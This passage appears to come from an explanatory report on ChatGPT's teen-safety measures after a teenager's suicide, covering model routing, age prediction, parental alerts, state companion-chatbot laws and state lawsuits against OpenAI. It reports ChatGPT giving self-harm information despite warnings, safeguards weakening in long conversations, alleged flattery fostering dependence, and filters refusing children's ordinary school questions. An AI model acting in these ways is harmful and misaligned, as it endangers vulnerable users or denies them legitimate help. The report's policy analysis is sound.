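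Switching models in the middle of a chat avoids any flaws in the first model's training, but the new model presumably still receives the earlier conversation as input. Anthropic's tests on conversations that had already gone badly suggest that some models recover well and others do not. Routing also depends on the software recognizing sensitive messages, so it has the same difficulty with ambiguous ones as the older classifiers.

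OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had kept GPT-4o available because some subscribers preferred its warmth and conversational style. OpenAI did not present the removal as a safety measure. Outside developers can still use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so they can build chatbots on it without ChatGPT's newer protections.

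### The refusal rule

These changes do not restore the rule whose removal Edelson PC considers the real cause of Adam's death. The family has also asked the court to order self-harm refusals that users cannot get around and the automatic ending of such conversations, but OpenAI has announced neither. The company says only that ChatGPT "is trained to refuse" requests for self-harm instructions and to display crisis resources instead.

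The family has a good argument on this point, because the test results show that training has made failures rarer without eliminating them. But ending conversations automatically would depend on a classifier, and the one that allegedly scored Adam's last photograph at 0 percent would not have ended the conversation when he sent it.

### False alarms, privacy and places to talk

Stronger protection has drawbacks even when it works. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the estimates are imperfect. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that deletes the images within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults about having to give up more personal information because the software had misjudged their age.

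The new filters can also block harmless requests. Ersoz and colleagues found that ChatGPT often refused a child's ordinary school questions about anatomy, history that involved quoted slurs, or how to avoid being hacked. Parents received no notice of these refusals. OpenAI has also faced pressure to refuse less, and when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and "preachy" replies. It has to check that such changes don't weaken protections for people in danger.

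Alerts are a harder problem because privacy is part of a chatbot's appeal to someone in distress. Research cited by Mock and colleagues found that adolescents often fear that if they tell a health provider about a problem, the provider will call their parents. A teenager who expects ChatGPT to alert their parents may say less, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. An alert could also put a child with abusive parents in more danger. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* described OpenAI as trying to balance teenagers' safety against their privacy.

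As a compromise, OpenAI has a person review each case and leaves the conversation out of the alert. This protects some privacy, although a stranger at the company may still read what the user wrote. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that reviewers of flagged accounts have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep the information confidential. The company has not published how many alerts it sends, how many are mistaken, or whether teenagers disclose less after their parents link an account. Without those figures, it is impossible to say whether the alerts do more good than harm overall, even if the argument for telling a parent is very strong in a case like Adam's.

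OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to send lonely users back to real people, which also has a commercial cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Matthew Raine and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to 'suicide coach'*). The same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its safeguards. *Litigation Case Study* describes both actions. Its publisher, the Center for Humane Technology, advised the Raines' lawyers.

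Senators introduced several bills that autumn. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under liability law. Whether they are products was still an open question in the ChatGPT litigation in May 2026. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions and require age checks. Neither bill was aimed at safeguards that weaken during a conversation.

The states moved faster, and laws in California and New York are now in force. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. As enacted in October 2025, it also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours when the company knows the user is a minor. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect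 suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. How far the two laws apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT depends on what counts as a companion chatbot.

Peart and colleagues criticize both laws for covering only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and not distress that emerges gradually. This gap is real, but it would have mattered less for Adam, who stated his intent plainly. The requirement to refer users to help would not have changed much for him, since ChatGPT was already giving him hotline warnings alongside dangerous information.

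The break reminder is the only one of these duties that depends on how long someone has been talking. Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day in March, so he would have seen about one reminder a day if he had used ChatGPT without interruption, and perhaps none if he had used it in shorter sessions. A reminder can shorten a conversation, which would help if safeguards erode, but it doesn't improve the next reply. A law aimed at erosion would be more useful if it required companies to test their models in conversations as long as the ones people actually have and publish the failure rate at each length.

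### The lawsuits by nine states

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, reinforced whatever users had told it about themselves and drew them "further and further into engagement". This argument concerns long use, but it is more about growing attachment than weakening safeguards.

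Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Their complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts, so nine state courts may now consider similar claims, Bernard and Hendrix report. The eight states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, that some of its protections are easy to get around, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

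OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued the company in September.

The states' main claims concern what OpenAI told the public, whereas the Raines have to show that a defect contributed to Adam's death. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations while it was assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe, that could support a claim of deception regardless of what happened in any one user's chats. To prove that OpenAI knew, the states would need dated internal tests, as the Raines would. The states could also examine whether OpenAI's claims about its newer protections are accurate, starting with the scores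 behind its claimed 50 percent improvement.
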